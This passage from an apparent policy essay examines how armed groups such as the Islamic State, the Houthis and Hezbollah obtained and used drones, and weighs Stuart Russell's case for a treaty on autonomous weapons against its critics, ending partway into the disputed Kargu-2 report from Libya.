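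The 2020 study concludes that the Islamic State's supply chains did not depend on territorial control, and that surviving cells could use similar ones. This is convincing for purchasing, which took place in countries where the group held no land, but less convincing for production. A cell can order parts from abroad, but it has nowhere to receive goods by the tonne and no foundry to send them to. The group's border department also could not have dealt with smugglers at Tal Abyad from a safe house.

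Damien Spleeters, who ran Conflict Armament Research's operations in Iraq and Syria, told the New York Times that the Islamic State developed a new series of launchers while several enemies were attacking it on several fronts. It still held part of Mosul at the time. This suggests that mass production could continue for a while as the group lost territory, but there is no sign that it continued after the group lost the cities.

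### Quadcopters from ordinary shops

The group's bombing drones were mostly quadcopters, small four-rotor aircraft that hobbyists and photographers buy. Its technicians altered them slightly to drop small munitions. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) gives the fullest account of where the drones came from. Don Rassler, a researcher at the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, combined court records from several countries with tracing work by Conflict Armament Research, and counted purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

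That total combines two different sets of purchases. Nine of the companies were in the United States and Canada, and between October 2014 and August 2015 they sold the group drone and rocket components and counter-surveillance equipment. Investigators believe the group wanted these mostly to protect itself against American drones. The other seven companies, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, sold the nine quadcopters that Conflict Armament Research traced. The evidence about the bomber drones therefore comes from nine aircraft, a small sample of the fleet. Because the two sets of sellers did not overlap, Rassler suspected that the group had other purchasing networks that nobody had yet found.

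Conflict Armament Research's later work supports that suspicion. By September 2019, its teams had documented 28 of the group's quadcopters and traced seven to distributors. A Singapore distributor had originally sold two of the seven. One of those two was part of a batch of 150 that went to a Dubai company in August 2016. The company said it had sold the drones one at a time through a small electronics shop. How that drone then reached Iraq is unknown. Officials might notice an order for several tonnes of industrial material, but the purchase of a single camera drone looks like any other customer's.

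The best-documented buyer was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi member of the group who had run technology companies in Britain with an older brother. On one day in March 2015, Sujan bought more than $16,000 worth of drone technology from one company, for delivery to a Turkish city near the Syrian border. These early purchases appear to have been legal. An air strike killed Sujan in Syria in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. According to Spanish police, the brother then rebuilt the business from Spain and kept sending drones and components until his arrest in September 2017.

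The group managed its drones much as it managed its mortars. Documents from Mosul include a four-page form with checks for before and after each flight, boxes for the type of mission and space for comments. Fighters were filling in such forms in 2015, about a year before the bombing campaign began, and "bombing" was already one of the mission types. The documents also record spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, a very small sum for an organisation that collected taxes.

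The Islamic State made less progress with more advanced systems. Conflict Armament Research found that the group had worked on a larger, faster drone and an automated anti-aircraft system. An engine for such a drone was found in Mosul, and its condition suggested that technicians had tried and failed to start it. Some suppliers for the anti-aircraft project became suspicious and ended their contracts. The group's specialists did build working prototypes of new weapons, but investigators found no evidence that it completed either of these two systems or used them in battle. By contrast, the group could buy quadcopters, for which a manufacturer had already solved the difficult engineering problems.

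### Counting the bombings

In October 2016 a bomb inside an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Within months the group was dropping munitions from drones across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period early that year, with 12 overhead at one point, and that the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". Some of the 70 may have been used for surveillance rather than bombing. Rassler found no case in which the group had used autonomous or pre-programmed drones, and thinks a number of operators controlled them remotely.

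According to Rassler, the campaign peaked in the spring of 2017 at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month. These numbers are uncertain because they come partly from the Islamic State's own propaganda. Motherboard's *The Islamic State Conducted Hundreds of Drone Strikes* reports that Nick Waters, an analyst at the investigative group Bellingcat, collected over a hundred images of drone attacks from the first 20 days of February. The Islamic State published only its successes, so Waters thought it had flown many more missions. The consultancy Armament Research Services estimated at least 200 armed attacks that month, according to IMI (2017), a German research group on militarisation.

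In June 2017 a soldier near Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, told French journalists that drones bombed his position 15 or 16 times every day. At that rate, one stretch of the front would have had over 400 bombings a month. The soldier may have been describing an unusually bad week, but the published range is probably too low for the worst periods.

By September the drones had almost disappeared. US-backed fighters reported seeing them seven times that month (Hennigan, 2017, *Islamic State’s Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*). Sightings by soldiers and bombings in propaganda videos are different measures, so we can't calculate the decline precisely. But a fall from several bombings a day to seven sightings in a month is too large for a change in counting to explain.

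### Many attacks and few deaths

Military officials believed the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in total. Anchorage Daily News' *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones* (2017), another reprinted New York Times report, reports more than a dozen Iraqi soldiers killed and more than 50 wounded. If the group carried out 60 bombings a month for only three months, it carried out 180, or roughly ten or more for each recorded death.

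The true toll was probably higher. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day injured in drone attacks. One week at that rate would produce more wounded than the official count, which seems to cover only soldiers. Some of the injured civilians presumably died, and nobody appears to have counted those deaths.

Even a toll several times higher would be small by the standards of that war. Jane's, a defence information company, counted 8,437 deaths in militant attacks in Iraq in 2016 and 3,378 in 2017 (The National, *Study shows a sharp drop in Iraq and Syria terror deaths*, 2018). Worldwide, it recorded more than 700 suicide attacks in 2017 that killed almost 4,000 people, or more than five per attack (IT-Online). A quadcopter carries a much smaller charge than a car or truck. Haugstvedt (2024) also found that most drone attacks by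 non-state groups have struck military and other hard targets, where people expect to come under fire.

The drones also did more than drop bombs, and Waters considered surveillance their greatest use by far. The group's operators used them to guide the drivers of suicide car bombs through the streets of Mosul and to correct the aim of mortars and rockets. Any deaths that resulted went into the totals for car bombs and mortars, so the figure for drones understates the programme's contribution to the killing. The drones also frightened people, and one Mosul resident described checking the sky every second before leaving the house.

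Commanders disagreed about how much the drones mattered. Thomas called them the most daunting problem of 2016. Major General Rupert Jones, the coalition's British deputy commander, said they were "not a game-changer", according to Long War Journal's *US-led coalition kills 3 Islamic State ‘drone experts’ in eastern Syria* (2017). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s IED-Hunters Have a New Target* (2017) described them as far less dangerous to American troops than roadside bombs had been. These views are compatible if the drones could delay an advance for a day without changing who won the battle, which is roughly what happened in Mosul.

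The number of attacks did not track the number of deaths for the group's violence as a whole, either. In 2017 it carried out over 4,500 attacks, slightly more than the year before, although it was losing its last cities. Deaths from militant attacks in Iraq fell by 60% in the same year. In The Sun Nigeria's *Global deaths caused by militant attacks falls*, which quotes him on the first half of 2017, Matthew Henman of Jane's attributed the worldwide fall in deaths mainly to less mass-casualty violence by the group in Iraq and Syria, as it lost ground and went back to smaller guerrilla operations. Attacks per month alone would not have shown the decline in the group's strength.

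### Why the drone campaign collapsed

The timing of the arrests in the purchasing network does not match the decline in drone use well. The first wave came in December 2015, ten months before the first drone killing and more than a year before the peak. It may have delayed the programme but did not prevent it. The second wave began on 22 September 2017, when the drones were already rare. Police in Spain and Bangladesh arrested the brother and 11 other people, and Danish police arrested another suspect at about the same time.

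Countermeasures probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme and sent dozens of specialists to the region. After a 2017 test in New Mexico of ten systems for bringing down small drones, the agency in charge concluded that most of the technologies were still immature. Troops in the field had jammers and other devices, and in the spring the largest drone manufacturer blocked its products from flying over much of Iraq and Syria. Yet the soldier near Raqqa described daily bombings in June, after both measures had begun. Rassler adds that the group had lost the advantage of surprise, since soldiers and civilians now watched for drones.

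Air strikes are a more plausible explanation for the decline. During the summer of 2017 American aircraft destroyed several drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, according to US officials, obtained, armed or distributed the drones. In mid-September further strikes killed three drone specialists near Mayadin in eastern Syria and destroyed a research workshop. CENTCOM's *Coalition airstrikes kill three ISIS drone experts* (2017) said these strikes greatly disrupted development. The September strikes came too late to explain much of the decline, and the officials who credited the air campaign were also running it. Still, trained pilots and engineers are harder to replace than quadcopters, and the timing of the summer strikes fits the decline.

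The loss of territory best matches the timing of the decline. The threat peaked during the battle for Mosul, where workshops, launch sites and enemy soldiers were all within a few kilometres of one another. Iraq declared victory there in July. By September the group was also losing Raqqa, and many of its remaining leaders had moved to a strip of towns along the Syrian-Iraqi border. Its operators had fewer places to work from, and its specialists had to gather where aircraft could find them. The loss of land and the air strikes therefore reinforced each other, and their effects cannot be separated using the existing record.

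A shortage of drones is the least supported explanation. Spleeters warned in September 2017 that unless governments dealt with the sources of the material, they would keep chasing new inventions, places and operators. Spanish police believed that the brother's network had kept sending drones until that month, and Iraqi forces were still recovering quadcopters from the group as late as 2019. The group could apparently still get drones after it had lost the places, and many of the people, that had made them useful in large numbers.

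## The argument that mass production is the real barrier, 2015 to 2026

The Islamic State seems to have run short of places and trained people before it ran short of drones. Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons will remove the need for most of those people, which would leave the supply of machines as the main thing governments can still control.

In 2015, Russell took his concerns about autonomous weapons to governments in Geneva, at a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Much of the early debate concerned machines that might kill civilians by mistake. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell calls that focus a strategic mistake. He worried more about machines that worked as intended, because one person could launch any number of them. In July 2015, 4,667 AI researchers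 and nearly 27,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban. Two years later, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which unknown attackers send tiny drones to kill politicians and students.

Russell has made the argument in several interviews and articles. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

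1. Software for autonomous weapons will spread, and nobody can recall it.
2. Nobody can prevent people from making small numbers of these weapons at home.
3. Very large numbers need industrial production.
4. A treaty with inspections can keep such production off the market.
5. A treaty would therefore cap the scale of an attack, counted in weapons used at once.

In 2022, Russell estimated that home-made weapons might raise civilian casualties in an atrocity from tens to hundreds, whether people or software steered them, and that swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

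Russell gives no calculation for either figure. The lower one is high compared with the Islamic State's record of hundreds of bombings and at most a few dozen recorded deaths, although that group mostly targeted soldiers rather than crowds. The upper one depends on drones that did not exist when he wrote. He says a standard shipping container could hold a million weapons a few centimetres across, but also that in 2022 a drone had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the computing and power for full autonomy. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which gives each of a million devices the space of a 4-centimetre cube. If the larger drones were 15 centimetres high, about 1,800 would fit. Going from thousands of weapons to a million therefore depends heavily on miniaturisation and on special-purpose chips that no workshop can make. This part of the argument supports Russell's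 view that the largest swarms need industry.

### One pilot per weapon

In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell said that someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were more effective than software at the time. He said pilots would become impractical and autonomy necessary only with tens of thousands of drones.

With one pilot per weapon, an attack by 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots. The Provisional IRA had a few hundred active members for much of its campaign, and Aum Shinrikyo's entire Japanese membership was about 10,000. Each extra pilot is also another person who might reveal the plan. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, so the limit becomes the supply of weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms, makes a similar point in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn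 on Drone Swarms* (2021), where he says that a security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors, but nobody could follow that many drones in a battle.

The number of pilots limits how many drones a group can use at once, but over a month one pilot can fly many drones in turn. Paul Scharre, who led the work on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, mostly under remote control and not cooperating with one another. Ukraine, however, can draw pilots from a whole army. There are also stages between one pilot per drone and no pilots. One Ukrainian unit, for example, assigns one operator to five bombers. A group's largest possible attack may therefore grow gradually as software improves, with no single moment at which the supply of drones starts to matter.

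### What Russell's critics accept

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks governments can contain the software. Scharre, whom Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, considers the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons "already too ubiquitous to stop". Thomas Callender of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed a ban partly because armed groups could already get the technology.

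People disagreed more about timing. In 2017 the Russian ambassador to the Geneva talks said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell told Crowder that a mass-produced version would take less than two years with an effort like the wartime Manhattan Project. By 2021 he still knew of no demonstration in which 10,000 drones worked together as a unit. In Kallenborn's largest military example, an American fighter aircraft released 103 drones, using a system that engineering students had designed. Armed groups will probably get software for a single crude weapon well before they get software that lets thousands of weapons divide up their targets. Without that coordination, many of the drones would be wasted on the same targets.

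Scharre also agrees that no one can control small numbers of autonomous drones. In Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?*, he said that a country or even an individual might be able to build a few hundred small ones. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he cited two recent attacks by non-state actors, one with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy to follow.

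This leaves a wide gap between "small" and "large" attacks. "Small" means dozens when Russell discusses pilots and a few hundred when Scharre discusses production, while "large" starts at tens of thousands. An attack with 2,000 autonomous weapons is neither. Few groups could find 2,000 pilots, but it is unclear whether anyone would notice a group collecting 2,000 drones. If supply controls can't prevent attacks of that size, the cap in Russell's conclusion is much higher than his three-figure estimate for home-made weapons suggests.

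### Where large numbers would come from

In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said the technology for a working prototype already existed and the barrier was mass production. Scharre largely agrees, since he thinks nobody could hide the production of millions of drones.

But a group can use drones that are mass-produced for consumers. The Combating Terrorism Center describes how the Chinese company DJI overtook its competitors by bringing much of its production in-house and achieving economies of scale. DJI's 2025 flagship costs less than $2,500 and can fly more than 20 miles from its operator. Ten thousand drones at that price would cost less than $25 million, which is far more than a small cell could afford but affordable for an organisation that taxes several million people. The organisation would still have to alter and arm each one, and that work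 may be the real limit for groups that rely on consumer drones.

Others expect the industrial requirement to weaken. A Hoover Institution paper argues that advanced manufacturing, small warheads and AI will give insurgents and terrorists the numbers and range that only wealthy states used to have. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects cheap precision weapons to be produced at a faster rate, which would make more of them available to thieves, smugglers and sponsors. Both claims are forecasts. The Islamic State did mass-produce conventional munitions, but only on land it governed. A group that governs territory could also keep inspectors out, so a treaty would restrict its suppliers but not its own workshops.

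Kallenborn expects some systems to stay out of reach of most groups. He thinks large armed ground vehicles, and swarms that operate on land, at sea and in the air together, will spread much more slowly than quadcopters. Russell's warning is specifically about small, mass-produced devices.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

Russell's model for a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make, yet nobody mass-produces them, and governments respond severely when a country such as Syria uses small amounts. He thinks the convention works because it keeps large quantities off the market.

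Companies help enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical firm that receives an order for hundreds of tons of a sensitive substance must identify the buyer. Irakli Beridze, formerly of the organisation that enforces the convention, told Breaking Defense that chemical companies hesitated at first and that the treaty would not work without them. The organisation has about 250 inspectors, who can quickly visit sites of reported violations. Russell considers the lack of verification and of industry duties a big weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union breached by running a huge biological weapons programme.

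Inspectors would find autonomy harder to detect than a banned chemical. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by a few lines of code or a switch, which its owner could change before or after a visit. Scharre raises the same problem and adds that few countries would let inspectors read the code. Yet he thinks the kind of arms control Russell wants is more feasible than other limits on autonomy. Nobody could approve a million targets by hand, so a swarm of a million armed drones must be autonomous, whatever its owner says about the software. This reasoning is strong for a million drones, but a state could plausibly say it had pilots for 2,000. It also works only once the drones are armed, because companies already fly more than 3,000 unarmed drones in aerial displays.

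The chemical comparison has other weaknesses. Russell probably overstates how easy chemical weapons are to make in bulk. The Aum cult had the ingredients, but its factory never reached production. That was before the convention came into force, so the difficulty of the work, as well as the convention, may partly explain why there has been no mass production since. A quadcopter is also much closer to a finished weapon than a drum of industrial chemicals is, so a buyer who gets past the controls has less left to do.

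Armies also had less to lose by giving up gas. Kallenborn notes that chemical weapons were hard to control because the wind could blow them back over an army's own troops or over civilians. Cheap drones, by contrast, have become central to the war in Ukraine. The trade in autonomous weapons has also already begun. Russell himself says that armed groups struggled with chemical and biological weapons partly because no company sells them, whereas several companies advertise drones that attack autonomously. One such drone, the Turkish Kargu, reached forces in Libya despite an arms embargo, according to the United Nations. A treaty would have to close down a business that governments support, which is harder than preventing one from starting.

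Beridze thought the production of small drones would be easier to hide than chemical plants, partly because it does not smell. He suggested that investigators could use AI to look for suspicious patterns in orders for parts. He also expected it to take years to bring industry, police and governments on board.

### Controls on civilian drones

Even a perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would leave civilian drone factories running. Russell therefore wants drone manufacturers to check who their customers are and report orders above a certain size. He also wants them to fit geofencing, which stops a drone from flying outside permitted areas, and hardware switches that can disable it. Intelligence services would watch for people who accumulate components or set up assembly lines. Remotely piloted weapons would be designed so that changing the software alone could not make them autonomous.

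Customer checks suit his argument fairly well, because he concedes that small purchases will get through, so the checks only have to catch large ones. But a large stock may consist of small purchases from unconnected sellers, which is how the Islamic State seems to have bought its quadcopters. Detecting a group that builds up its stock slowly would require sellers in different countries to share their records and someone to review them.

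Russell's first premise, that nobody can stop harmful code from spreading, is a problem for geofencing because it also applies to code that disables safeguards. He accepts that people can defeat any computer security measure but thinks such measures are still worth having. The largest drone manufacturer's geofencing restrictions over Iraq and Syria in 2017 did not end the bombing there. A hardware safeguard has an advantage over a software one because an attacker has to disable it on each drone separately. This takes the most effort for attackers who use many drones, whom Russell wants to stop. These safeguards do not affect drones that people already own.

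Kallenborn suggests that the United Nations Security Council could extend resolution 1540 to drone swarms, a less ambitious step than a new treaty. The resolution requires every state to pass laws that keep chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from non-state actors. Extending it would oblige governments to police drone swarm sales without asking them to give up their own weapons.

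In late 2019 Russell joined a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark. They discussed a compromise treaty that would ban only autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Armies could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, while the small anti-personnel weapons that make the largest swarms possible would be illegal. Russell considers this better than nothing, but he expects that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit and that a black market in small autonomous weapons would emerge. His argument relies on a treaty to prevent such a market, so his forecast counts against this version of the ban.

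### Defences, outlaws and exports

Scharre's main reply was a December 2017 article criticising the film *Slaughterbots*. His think tank's online introduction to the article, CNAS (2017), includes his verdict that the film is "very much science fiction". He listed four assumptions behind the plot, which he rated somewhere between questionable and fanciful: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

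Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure and that even chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Governments were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and he expected them to invest more as the threat grew. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure against very large swarms. The one laser system he mentioned dealt with a single drone at a time. He added that defensive drones would have to be in position almost everywhere someone might attack.

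Later evidence supports some of Russell's pessimism. CNAS (2025) found that the Pentagon's testing of counter-drone prototypes fosters false confidence, because the tests often use unrealistic stand-ins for enemy drones. Kallenborn recalled a modelling study by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which about half of eight attacking drones typically got past a destroyer's defences. Cities are harder to defend than warships. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, wrote on the legal site Lawfare that defending cities is a hard research problem and that governments cannot spread secret military equipment over them or put it in the back of police cars.

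An imperfect defence can still help, but how much it helps depends on the number of drones in the attack. If it stops nine drones in ten, two get through in an attack of 20, and 1,000 get through in an attack of 10,000. Good countermeasures are therefore also a reason to limit the supply of drones, because they work best against small attacks.

Scharre and Russell disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In his 2018 reply, Scharre wrote that non-state actors were unlikely to acquire enough drones, or drones capable enough, to count as weapons of mass destruction, so he also sees a limit to what such groups can do. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) says that the two sides agree on what is technically feasible and differ over how people and institutions will react. Scharre expects governments to keep the most dangerous weapons from terrorists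 without a ban. Russell expects weapons that factories legally make by the million to reach them, and compares these weapons to the 75 million Kalashnikov rifles that he says are in private hands. Governments have controlled some other arms, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, far more tightly. Small autonomous drones would probably spread more like the rifles if they became as cheap and common, but nobody has yet produced them on that scale.

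Callender (2017) replied more bluntly for the Heritage Foundation in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, calling a ban "symbolic at best" because it would bind lawful nations while rogue states and non-state actors went on building the weapons. This objection is only partly effective against Russell, whose argument assumed that manufacturers would obey a treaty and that terrorists could not replace them, not that terrorists would obey it. Callender's point about rogue states is harder to answer, since a single government outside the treaty could run a factory and supply the groups it sponsors. Inspections might reveal such a factory, but inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses to join.

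Robert Trager, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered Russell's 2022 essay more sympathetically. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he proposed that governments first try to stop advanced autonomous weapons from spreading, and work on norms against their use second. He doubted that a ban was possible, because major powers do not usually give up an important military technology without a substitute. He argued that they signed the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purposes, and that the Soviet Union's cheating therefore did limited damage to other members' security. He expected autonomous weapons to do things that no other weapon can, so that neither the major powers nor their smaller rivals would renounce them.

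Trager's plan may lose little if the aim is only to limit what armed groups can get. Those groups need someone to sell or give them the weapons, and governments can restrict exports while keeping their own arsenals. Russell's 2022 article also calls for measures against proliferation and cites the rules on nuclear materials as a precedent, so the two proposals overlap. But under Trager's plan the factories stay open, and weapons can go missing from any shipment, depot or battlefield. Trager acknowledged that the plan would require security guarantees for countries that gave up a means of defence, and that it might not work.

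### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In 2017 Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even, which now looks about right. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision, and years of talks produced no treaty.

Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons is broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations on 29 October 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The CCW committee chair, a Peruvian diplomat, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years. Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement midway through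 the CCW's review conference in November.

The conference ended on 21 November with less than that. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold adds that the instrument has no settled legal status, and that opponents could use a later CCW meeting to delay its adoption as a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

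Russell predicted in 2022 that the issue would move to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot stop a treaty. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after another consensus body had failed to agree on it. That route could produce a ban without Russia or the United States, but the ban would do much less to keep large quantities off the market, because it could close factories only in the countries that join.

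## The spread of armed drones and local workshops, 2018 to 2026

While governments debated a treaty in Geneva, armed groups in Africa and the Middle East began using commercially available drones or learned from a sponsor how to build their own. Other groups with access to the same markets did neither. Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, social scientists at Texas Tech University, have studied why some groups adopt drones and others do not.

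According to Chávez and Swed (2020), earlier research mostly described non-state drone users as jihadists with Iranian sponsorship and land in the Middle East. They attributed this to a focus on military-grade drones. Only three groups had obtained these, all of them clients of Iran: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. When Chávez and Swed included consumer drones, they found a far more varied set of users. Their larger study, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2024), compiled data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and tested which characteristics predicted a drone programme. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor. Iranian sponsorship was also significant, and drug-trafficking groups and groups that attacked more intensively were more likely to adopt drones.

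This is better evidence than a collection of success stories because the data also cover groups without drones. It is weaker evidence about supply, because the result for ties does not show whether an ally's trainers, money or drones made the difference. It also concerns only whether a group had a drone programme, not how many drones it could use. Swed (2019), in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, explains that the data come from open sources, and groups with famous allies probably attract more reporters and researchers, which could make ties look more important than they are. The period also ends before the war in Ukraine made cheap armed drones common.

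### How groups learn to use a consumer product

In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear describe how violent groups typically take up new consumer technology, a pattern they call an adoption curve. VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, summarises its four stages. In early adoption, a group tries the technology and mostly fails. During iteration, companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits too. In the breakthrough stage, the group's success rate rises markedly. In the competition stage, companies and governments develop countermeasures, and the outcome is uncertain.

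Iteration is the stage that matters most for manufacturing barriers, because a company's engineers solve the group's technical problems, as they did with the Islamic State's quadcopters. But this applies only to products that companies sell to the public, so the curve is a poor guide to the biological weapons that Aum Shinrikyo failed to make, such as anthrax.

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, has applied the curve to Africa. In *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, Dass (2025) counted at least nine countries where non-state actors had acquired and used drones. Most groups began with filming and reconnaissance and later moved on to attacks, so Dass suggests that these harmless-looking uses may warn of violent ones. The warning can come very early, as with Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, which used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an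 American base in Kenya in January 2020 but had still not carried out an armed drone attack by October 2025. The curve also can't show how many groups gave up after their first failures.

In a later article, *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Dass (2026) argues that terrorist groups rarely invent anything. They adapt or copy what already exists, which counts as innovation once they use it. In Dass's account, the internal causes of innovation are a group's goals, leaders, doctrine, technical skill, and access to hardware, which depends on money and territory. The external causes are technical developments elsewhere, the transfer of knowledge, and adversity, such as a stronger enemy or a shortage of weapons. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important external cause.

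Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began using armed drones in mid-2023, when the group was in decline and its leader wanted to improve its image. It got them with help from the Houthis, whose ideology it rejects. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that took Damascus in 2024, had a drone unit that spent more than ten years on research, development and training.

Dass's model includes so many causes that it can be made to fit almost any case after the event, and most of Dass's examples are groups that succeeded. Still, its emphasis on knowledge passing between groups agrees with Chávez and Swed's statistics, which come from a different method. There is also some direct evidence that written and filmed instructions are not enough. In late 2024 the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin, according to UN experts whom Dass cites. It is unlikely to have taken that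 risk if its fighters there could have learned everything from videos. The trainers' tasks included deploying drones and helping to acquire and assemble them, so they may have brought supplier contacts as well as tacit knowledge.

### Yemen, where a sponsor taught assembly

"Local production" can mean at least three things. A workshop may fit explosives to a finished drone, assemble a drone from imported parts, or make the parts. If imports stopped, arming and assembly would end when stocks of drones and parts ran out. Only a group that makes its own parts could carry on, and it would still need raw materials.

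The Houthis are the best-documented case of a group that moved beyond receiving finished weapons. The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, a 2026 study of Iran and its allies, draws on more than 250 interviews and on databases of seized cargo. It describes a "capability ladder" in which Iran and Hezbollah cultivate a group, train it, give it long-range weapons and finally teach it to build its own. Few groups reach the last step. Hezbollah itself started low on the ladder, and in the mid-2000s it needed an Iranian technician to fix mechanical problems in one of its first three Iranian drones.

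The Houthis' military capability grew faster than any other group's. In 2004 they were a small insurgency with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. Ten years later they seized Yemen's capital and gained a large arsenal of missiles, along with many of the soldiers who knew how to use them. Iran also increased its support. In the first year of the war that followed, complete Iranian weapons made up 37.5% of the items intercepted on their way to the group. By 2024 that share was below 14%, and most of the other items were components and raw materials.

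These percentages describe what patrols caught, which may differ from what got through. If smugglers had moved complete weapons to safer routes, the share of complete weapons among seizures would have fallen without any change in Yemen's workshops. But the Houthis had learned to repair their own drones by then, and the seized cargo is hard to explain unless someone in Yemen was assembling the parts.

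Interdiction records also show that about 60% of the components and materials in the Qasef-2K, a Houthi attack drone, are Chinese and around 15% are Iranian, with smaller shares from countries such as India, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain. The Century Foundation sums this up as "Made in China, Assembled in Yemen". The engine is the largest single component that such groups must import, and their ability to build drones in quantity depends on a steady supply of engines. The Houthis probably fabricate some parts from imported materials, but on this evidence they mainly assemble drones, and a complete supply cut would eventually stop production.

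Supply on this scale can go unnoticed for a long time. Spanish and German investigators believe that one buyer for Hezbollah obtained enough components for 1,500 to 2,000 drones, about as many as the group had in its whole attack fleet before 2023. Investigators uncovered the network only after they recovered an engine from a drone that had hit a retirement home in Israel in October 2024. Russell and Scharre agree that nobody can prevent a few hundred weapons, but they left open what happens between that number and the tens of thousands that need industry. Hezbollah apparently reached the middle of that range with commercial parts, though it is unclear whether it could have launched so many drones at once.

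By 2024 the Houthis had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships and at Israel, some over distances of up to 2,600 kilometres. In their largest documented drone attack, on 9 March 2024, American and allied forces reported shooting down at least 28 drones over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. Nobody reported casualties. The group also claimed the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants, saying it had used ten drones, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, so that attack is not a reliable measure of what the Houthis can do.

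Houthi drones alone have caused few recorded deaths. In January 2019 a drone exploded above a military parade in Yemen and killed at least six people, and in July 2024 another reached Tel Aviv and killed one man. As with the Islamic State's bombers, much of the drones' effect went beyond deaths. Shipping companies sent vessels around Africa to avoid the Red Sea, and the defenders often fired missiles that cost far more than the drones they destroyed.

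Iranian sponsorship may not account for all of this, because the Houthis also captured a capital, an army and major ports, and they govern millions of people. No other group in this section has all of these advantages, so it is impossible to measure their separate effects. Iran's closest allies in Iraq have launched hundreds of drone strikes without building up their own production, probably because Iran can send finished weapons across the border. A group may therefore lack a workshop only because it doesn't need one.

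### Libya and the disputed Kargu report

In Libya, a sponsor delivered finished weapons, and what those weapons did is disputed. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting a year earlier between the government in Tripoli and the rival army of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating forces, and described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets reported this as the first time a machine had killed people without a human making the decision.

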